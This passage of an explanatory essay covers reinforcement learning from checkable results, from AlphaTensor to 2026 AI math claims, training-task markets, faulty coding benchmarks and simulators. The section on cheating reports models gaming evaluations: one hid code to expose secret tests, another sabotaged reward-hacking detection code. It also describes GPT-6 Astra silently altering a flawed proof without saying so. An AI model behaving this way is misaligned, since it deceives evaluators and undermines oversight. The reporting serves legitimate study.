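Every move subtracts one point, so this game scores −3 and the obvious method scores −4. The opening move is hard to find because it leaves four terms on the board, as many as before, while the obvious method clears one term per move. A player has to look ahead to see why the opening move is good.

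For matrices, the board is a three-dimensional array of numbers called a tensor, T. A move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and it changes the board to

T − u ⊗ v ⊗ w,

where each entry of u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the product of one number from each list. For 4 × 4 matrices each list has 16 numbers. AlphaTensor chose them from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which allows 5⁴⁸ moves, or more than 10³³. A Go player has at most a few hundred.

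The training resembles AlphaZero's, except that the search can't list every move, so it considers only a sample that the network proposes. A player who reaches the move limit before clearing the board loses extra points, based on an estimate of how many more moves it would take to finish. DeepMind used no human algorithms as examples, but created practice boards with at least one known solution by choosing random moves and adding up their contributions.

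AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for that size, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one from 80 to 76. Anyone can confirm these results by multiplying out the terms. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a different kind of computer search to multiply 5 × 5 matrices with 95 multiplications in the same special arithmetic, one fewer than AlphaTensor had needed. AlphaTensor therefore found things nobody knew, though other methods could find more.

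### AlphaDev, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game with computer code. Each move added one machine instruction to a program for sorting a very short list, and the reward depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it ran. For lists this short, people can check correctness by testing every possible ordering. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the new routines, which made sorting very long lists about 1.7% faster. The discovery may not have been far from what programmers already knew. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, soon got GPT-4 to remove the same instruction by giving it the human version and some prompting.

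AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, relied on much more human material. It started from a language model trained on code and mathematics, and another model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million statements in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. When a target problem was very hard, it generated many variants and trained on them while it worked on the target. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for some of them. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions. AlphaProof outdid most of the contestants, but it did not add to what mathematicians knew, because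 the organisers already had proofs of all the problems.

AlphaEvolve (2025) produced new results without any reinforcement learning of its own. Google's Gemini models proposed changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scored each version, and the best ones went into the prompts for the next round, while the network's weights stayed the same. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where AlphaTensor had not beaten Strassen's 49. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A model that has learned from human text can therefore find something new with search and a good evaluator. The Gemini models had already been through their usual training, so these results can't show how much any earlier reinforcement learning helped.

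### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that the fluid can do so when a smooth outside force acts on it, a version of the problem that the prize rules allow.

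OpenAI had been training the model behind the result since 28 August. The company set groups of agents (copies of the model that work independently and exchange messages) on all the open Millennium problems. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in some 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the earlier solution, shared the most useful ideas between groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (13 million per agent) in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean. The run cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

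Lean's acceptance of the code makes the theorem very probably true, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two proofs in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found differences. One step of the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a simple inequality. The proof wrongly factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the original was correct. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain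 a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised not to rush its review. Under its rules, a solution must have been in print for two years and be generally accepted before the institute will consider awarding a prize. OpenAI says it won't claim one.

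It is harder to establish how much the result owed to other people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which it later traced to the pair. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force after learning of their work, as Scientific American reported. He also asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the work, but at first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, according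 to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Outsiders can't check this. Even if OpenAI is right, the rumour was useful because it suggested that these problems were within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing.

### 722 manuscripts in one release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly every paper reportedly came from one agent answering one prompt, which would be stronger evidence of what the trained model can do than the Navier–Stokes run, where 10,000 agents had days to search. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks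 people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and considered seven relevant, and Lean had verified one of those seven, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

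Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs that Lean has not verified to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model can solve. If each group of results answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried.

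Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of ones so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release is partly an example of a model setting its own problems. The usual difficulty with such problems is that a new and correct theorem may not be one that anybody needs.

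### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI made further claims on 26 October, including a disproof of a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It also claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members don't claim to understand fully.

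The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this view, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work following an approach that a person had laid out. The result is new because nobody had completed the proof, but most of its main ideas may not be new.

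On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

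This is a much more thorough check than most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have had, and it leaves little doubt that the hypothesis is true. How Alpöge and Claude divided the work is less clear. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he hasn't mastered those parts of the argument. James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct, said that mathematicians had mainly wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. If knowledge means a justified answer, the Riemann proof qualifies, but no person yet has an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

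On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem with no outside force. Their 79-page paper depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released, so nobody else could check it in full.

### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind CRISPR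 gene editing, but Anthropic has not worked out what it does, and no journal had reviewed the research.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says its agents located themselves. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reported that he had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them.

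If Anthropic is right about the training data, Claude found the system independently. But if Mestre is right about his dates, at least one group of people already knew about it, so the finding fails the strongest test, that nobody knew it before. The agents may still have done in a day what takes an experienced scientist weeks or months. Either way, the episode is weak evidence about learning from checked results, because no verifier scored the finding and Anthropic has not shown that any such training led to it.

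### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

A language model's discovery can draw on pretraining, reinforcement learning, search during the attempt and help from people. Outsiders can separate these contributions much more fully for some systems than for others.

| Result | Human material | Reinforcement learning | Effort on the problem itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | The rules of the game | All of the learning, with artificial examples | Search on every move |
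| AlphaDev | Instruction set, sorting tests | All of the learning | Search on every move |
| AlphaProof | Text, Lean proofs, about a million problems | Central, and continued on the target | Up to three days per problem |
| AlphaEvolve | Text, the evaluators | None in the system itself | Repeated rewriting of programs |
| Navier–Stokes | Text, a stored copy of the web, researchers' guidance | Not disclosed | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours |
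| 722 manuscripts | Text, at least some of the problems | Not disclosed | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average |
| Riemann hypothesis | Text, Alpöge's approach | Not disclosed | Months of work with Claude |
| Enzyme system | Text, a DNA database | Not disclosed | 950 agents for 21 hours |

Even with full disclosure, the effects of training and search would be hard to separate because they multiply. Suppose a trained model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the crucial idea in one independent attempt. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 86%. If the pretrained version had a 1 in 5 million chance, the same 10,000 attempts would succeed about 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning and the large number of agents would both have been necessary, and neither could be assigned a definite share of the credit.

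A more useful question is whether the pretrained model would have succeeded with the same agents, tools and budget. This repeats the comparison between sharpening and expansion on problems where a success adds to human knowledge. An independent panel of mathematicians has urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October, OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning and average computing figures, but not the prompts or the computing used for each problem. Full disclosure would help show how much search contributed, but separating the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning would still require running an earlier version of the model on the same problems.

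AlphaTensor is the clearest evidence that learning from checked results can produce new knowledge. It was not trained on mathematical text, so its algorithms must have come from practice, search and the way its designers set up the game. But a few exact rules describe the whole problem in that game. Nobody has a comparable game for the Riemann hypothesis, where a solver needs concepts that mathematicians built up over centuries and that a model can learn from text. The language-model results matter far more to mathematicians, but they are much weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning contributed.

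The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, could be an informative test. Witten sees no work on it comparable to Balaban's programme that a model could build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

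## Why are real tasks with known answers hard to train on?

Companies mostly want language models to do work like repairing software or preparing accounts, where somebody already knows a right result or can write a test for one. These tasks are hard to train on with RLVR, even though their results can be checked, because each one costs money to make, the tests are often wrong, and a model can learn very little from a single score at the end of a long attempt.

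### An answer key is not a game

Self-play in Go never runs out of new positions at the right level, but a problem with a known answer is only one problem, and it is useful for training only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't always produce a new one. The competition problem about numbers that add up to 17 has the answer 12, but it has no answer if the 17 is replaced with 5, 7, 11 or 13. Writing a good variant takes someone who understands why 17 works. An old problem may also have appeared in the pretraining text, along with its solution.

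Developers therefore look for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. One person suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, and to check, the builder may have to pay a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

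The band of useful difficulty moves up as models improve. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, which sells simulated financial work, estimates that environments need to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep teaching the best models, according to Inc. Russia. His company stands to benefit from that claim, but the need for harder tasks follows from how RLVR works.

### Programs that write the problems

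One way round this is to write programs that generate problems. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 of these programs, called environments, by hand. Each consists of a question template, a generator that fills it in and a verifier that checks the answer. The sorting environment, for example, picks random numbers, asks the model to sort them without running code, and compares the answer with the output of a sorting program.

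The verifier can be much simpler than a program that solves the problem. The environment creates an integration problem by generating a function, differentiating it and giving the model the derivative to integrate. It creates a Sudoku by blanking out some cells of a finished grid, then accepts any answer that obeys the rules.

Each environment has levels of difficulty, with longer lists to sort at higher levels, for example. Training starts at the lowest level. When at least 90% of the model's attempts at the current top level are correct, the next level opens, and the lowest levels eventually drop out. This raises the difficulty as the model improves, which is part of what playing against a copy of itself does in Go.

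Zeng and colleagues tested whether adjusting the difficulty matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication, with and without the adjustment. When the maximum difficulty was fixed at a low level, the model mastered all the problems and stopped learning. When it was fixed at a high level, the model kept learning, but a much smaller share of the problems produced the mix of right and wrong attempts that training needs.

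The researchers also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better when trained on more environments, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with RLVR for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving.

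| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| More of the original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The comparison favours the new environments because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems, so almost any new material might have helped. In a fairer test, the researchers took a model with no earlier reinforcement learning of this kind and trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The first copy scored about 2 points higher on average, although the two did about equally well on AIME.

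DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Zeng and colleagues say their own method is far cheaper, but they don't estimate the labour cost of writing 400 environments. When they had leading language models write environments, the questions tended to be ambiguous, the generators unreliable and the verifiers too prone to mishandling unusual answers. Still, on the ladder of Yang and colleagues, 400 generators are a much better use of human effort than 103,000 separate answers.

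### What realistic tasks cost

A short program can generate sorting problems, but it can't generate realistic company accounts or the kind of bug that turns up in a large software project. People who build training tasks have to take these from real records or pay someone to invent them.

Software has the best records, but much of the raw material is unusable. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how one public collection, SWE-rebench, filters about 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to a project. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem clearly and that come with tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the system runs the tests. At least one test has to fail before the change, all the failing tests have to pass after it, and nothing else may break. This leaves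 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original pull requests. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to get more private code for this purpose.

For office work, companies build copies of the software and fill them with invented documents. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants help write the cases. One case, a wrongful-death lawsuit against a care home, includes more than 100 fictional documents, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*.

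People in the trade gave Barber and Denain similar price estimates. Most individual tasks sell for between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

The market has grown quickly:

- By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments.
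- Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite.
- American companies sell Chinese developers roughly $500 million worth of training data, some of it in the form of environments, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.
- Investors put $40 million into one environment builder in July 2026 (Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta insiders among them) and $16 million into another in October, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reported.

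Spending more doesn't guarantee quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees found managing contractors and checking their work harder than hiring them, partly because a contractor may have a language model do the job. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Even a good environment loses value as models improve, and according to ChinaTalk, sellers hurry to find as many customers as possible before it becomes obsolete.

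A bad task also wastes computing power. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a long task will soon take half a million tokens per attempt, or $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. Five training runs with 64 attempts each would then cost $2,400 per task. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The total also depends heavily on the assumed price, and at $1 per attempt it would be $320.

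### Tests that mark wrongly

One of Go's main advantages was its exact score. Software tests always give a clear pass or fail, but OpenAI found in 2026 that many of them give the wrong result.

It first examined SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

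- **Tests that were too strict (35.5%).** One problem asked for a program to take account of type labels when drawing diagrams. The tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed.
- **Tests that asked for too much (18.8%).** Another problem described one error in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had corrected three.
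- **Other faults (5.1%).**

OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the benchmark's 500. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But models solved some of them, probably because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on the project's release notes.

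OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later found that it was no better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers who reviewed it separately found 249 (34.1%). Many of the tasks the engineers flagged had a different fault, with tests that check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

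The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score only about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests probably account for some of those points, and copying may account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' change histories.

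Training on a faulty test also changes the model. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the problem whose test requires an unmentioned function name. Eight do what the problem asks, but only one of them happens to use that name.

| Attempt | Number | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the expected name | 1 | +3.87 |
| Correct, with another name | 7 | −0.26 |
| Wrong | 8 | −0.26 |

Training discourages the seven good solutions as much as the eight bad ones, and it rewards a lucky guess. The checks used to build SWE-rebench can't prevent this, because they only confirm that the original programmer's solution passes. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of their training tasks have such faults. But three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and most training tasks probably get less scrutiny.

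### Earning the reward by cheating

Even when the tests are well written, a model may get the reward without solving the task, by finding the answer online or looking up a later version of the project in which somebody fixed the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

The organisation METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, found how much difference cheating can make when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.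 METR (2026) gives three estimates of its time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust measurements, and it thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators who catch a model cheating can change its score, but in training, a successful cheat that goes undetected gets the same reward as honest work. If two of 64 attempts solve a task honestly and six succeed by cheating undetected, three quarters of the rewarded attempts teach the model to cheat.

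Learning to cheat on training tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model extra text about ways to cheat in programming tasks, such as making a program stop early and signal success. They then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming environments that were open to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. RLHF made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

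Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The researchers think pretraining had linked cheating with other bad conduct, and the new instruction broke that link. The experiment shows that cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked environments where they worked.

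Penalising the cheating that developers notice could also teach a model to hide its cheating. METR says it might become more worried if future models appeared to cheat far less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its private reasoning.

### How much one mark can teach

Even a perfect test gives little information about a long attempt. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass or fail carries on average

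H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

When p is 1%, a success carries 6.64 bits because it is surprising, but it happens only one time in 100. A failure carries just 0.014 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt makes no difference. This table uses Mechanize's figure of half a million tokens per attempt:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit | Chance of a success in 64 attempts |
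|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 500,000 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.1 million | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.2 million | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 44 million | 6% |

Reinforcement learning gives a model little feedback for the amount of work it does. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared it to sucking supervision through a straw. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write for hours to get a single bit of information. Ord estimated that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn from, per hour of training, by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and he expects longer tasks to make this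 worse.

The calculation is correct, but a small number of bits can still change a program a lot. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games. Each result (win, draw or loss) carries at most 1.6 bits, so all of them would fit in nine megabytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and the correctness marks total less than 0.7 megabytes.

These two programs had other sources of information. AlphaZero also learned from its search, which supplied a target for every move, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. A few bits of information may be enough to choose between methods that a model already knows, which fits the evidence that RLVR mostly sharpens existing abilities. But they are a very poor way to teach a model facts it has never seen, such as how a particular company keeps its accounts.

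### Which step deserves the credit?

Karpathy also objects that the mark applies to the whole attempt, so wrong turns in a successful attempt get as much credit as the steps that worked. A person would look back and work out which parts went well. Researchers call the problem of working out which steps deserve credit *credit assignment*, and Yang and colleagues consider it central in tasks with many steps.

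Suppose one early decision in a long task, such as reading the project's documentation first, raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%. To distinguish this from luck with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors), a developer needs about 100 attempts with the decision and 100 without it. At $7.50 per attempt, learning about this one decision costs $1,500. The attempts can be spread across different tasks, so the cost falls if the same habit helps in many of them. This may be why one researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that draw on common skills.

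Developers can also try to get more information out of each attempt by giving *partial credit*. A repair that has to pass 20 tests then earns a score from 0 to 20, which can carry up to 4.4 bits. But if 19 of the tests check features that already work, a model that changes nothing scores 95%. The designer has to decide which partial results are real progress, as OpenAI Five's designers did when they rewarded players for collecting gold.

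Checking each step would deal with credit assignment more directly. Lean does this for formal proofs and can identify the first line that fails. Most other work needs either a human checker, which brings back the labour RLVR was meant to save, or another language model, which the policy may learn to exploit. Karpathy gives this risk of exploitation as the main reason checking each step is hard to automate.

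Written feedback can carry much more information than a score. The mathematical function from SWE-bench Verified missed solutions equal to zero. A failed test gives the model at most one bit of information, while a sentence naming the missing solution tells it what to fix. The model can use that sentence on its next attempt, but GRPO trains the model only on the final reward. To make the improvement last, developers could train the model to imitate its corrected attempt, so that it learns from every token.

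Some companies already train models to imitate successful attempts from their environments. Barber and Denain report that this practice is growing for tasks that use tools, because a single successful attempt is enough. Imitation doesn't help with a task that neither the model nor its teachers can do, because there is no successful attempt to imitate.

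## Can simulations stand in for the real world?

Trial and error is slow and risky in the physical world, and realistic digital tasks are expensive to make. A simulation could make trial and error faster and safer, because a computer can run thousands of attempts at once and failures do almost no harm. The difficulty is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulation acts in the real world. Engineers have made this gap small enough for policies trained in simulation to control a robot hand and the plasma in a fusion machine. The gap is much harder to close, or even to measure, in tasks that depend on how people behave.

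### What a simulator has to supply

The rules of Go are a perfect simulator, but for most activities somebody has to build one. The simulator has to be fast because learning takes many attempts. DeepMind ran 5,000 copies of its plasma simulator in parallel, and training still generally took one to three days.

A simulator also has to be accurate in the situations the policy will reach, which may not be the ones people have recorded. For example, records of airline flights contain almost no stalls, but a program learning to fly from scratch will stall often.

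The goal has to be measurable inside the simulation. Measuring it can be easier there than in reality because the program stores the exact position of every object, but the program can't score anything its designers left out. For example, a simulated kitchen can count bowls of soup without modeling how the soup tastes.

Finally, rare events have to occur often enough in training for the system to learn from them. If a child runs into the road once in 100,000 car journeys, a simulator can make it happen in every tenth journey, but it can't include a danger that nobody thought of.

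### How training finds the simulator's mistakes

Training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulation, including actions that score well only because the simulation is wrong. Suppose engineers want a legged robot to move as fast as possible. Their simulator checks 100 times a second whether a foot has sunk into the floor and, if so, pushes it out. By mistake, each push also moves the robot 4 centimetres forward. The robot could then learn to move by repeatedly pressing its feet into the floor, which would not work on a real one.

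| Way of moving | Foot contacts per second | Real speed (metres per second) | Simulated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| Running | 4 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| Trembling on the spot | 50 | 0 | 2.00 |

Engineers who compared the simulator with recordings of walking and running would find it accurate to within 9%. But a policy trained in it will eventually tremble a little, gain some speed from that and learn to tremble more. The resulting strategy doesn't work on the real robot.

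Small random errors cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose 100 strategies are equally good, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5%. The top-scoring strategy will look about 12.5% better than it is, on average, because it had the largest error in its favor. With 10,000 strategies, the figure is about 19%. Searching more strategies therefore makes the top score less reliable, even with the same simulator.

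Engineers have two main defences against simulator errors. They can keep the policy away from situations where they know the simulator is wrong, for instance by ending any attempt in which a foot trembles. They can also vary the simulator at random. If the faulty push ranges from 4 centimetres backwards to 4 centimetres forwards, trembling gains nothing on average, and running becomes the better strategy again as long as the policy can't detect which push it has been given.

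### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand using only simulated practice. An existing program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy controlling the hand had to learn only two movements: turning the top face and flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

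The researchers first had to improve the simulator, because the joints of the real and simulated hands moved differently when given the same commands. In the real hand, the lower part of a finger bends before the tip. They added simulated tendons and pulleys and adjusted them to match recordings of the real hand, which significantly improved performance. They also built the simulated cube out of 26 pieces, so that its faces could jam or snap into place like a real cube's.

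They then randomised the simulation's physics and appearance, and automatically widened the range of variation as training went on. The policy had a memory and showed signs of adjusting to the particular physics it met during an attempt, so the real hand was one more variation to adjust to.

OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 turns to undo, but in only 20% with the hardest scrambles. The hand also relied on a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips and, in some experiments, on sensors inside the cube that measured the angle of each face.

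### DeepMind's control of fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the extremely hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. Engineers usually run the magnets with several separate controllers, which take a lot of work to redesign for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced them with one neural network that adjusted all 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss research tokamak 10,000 times a second.

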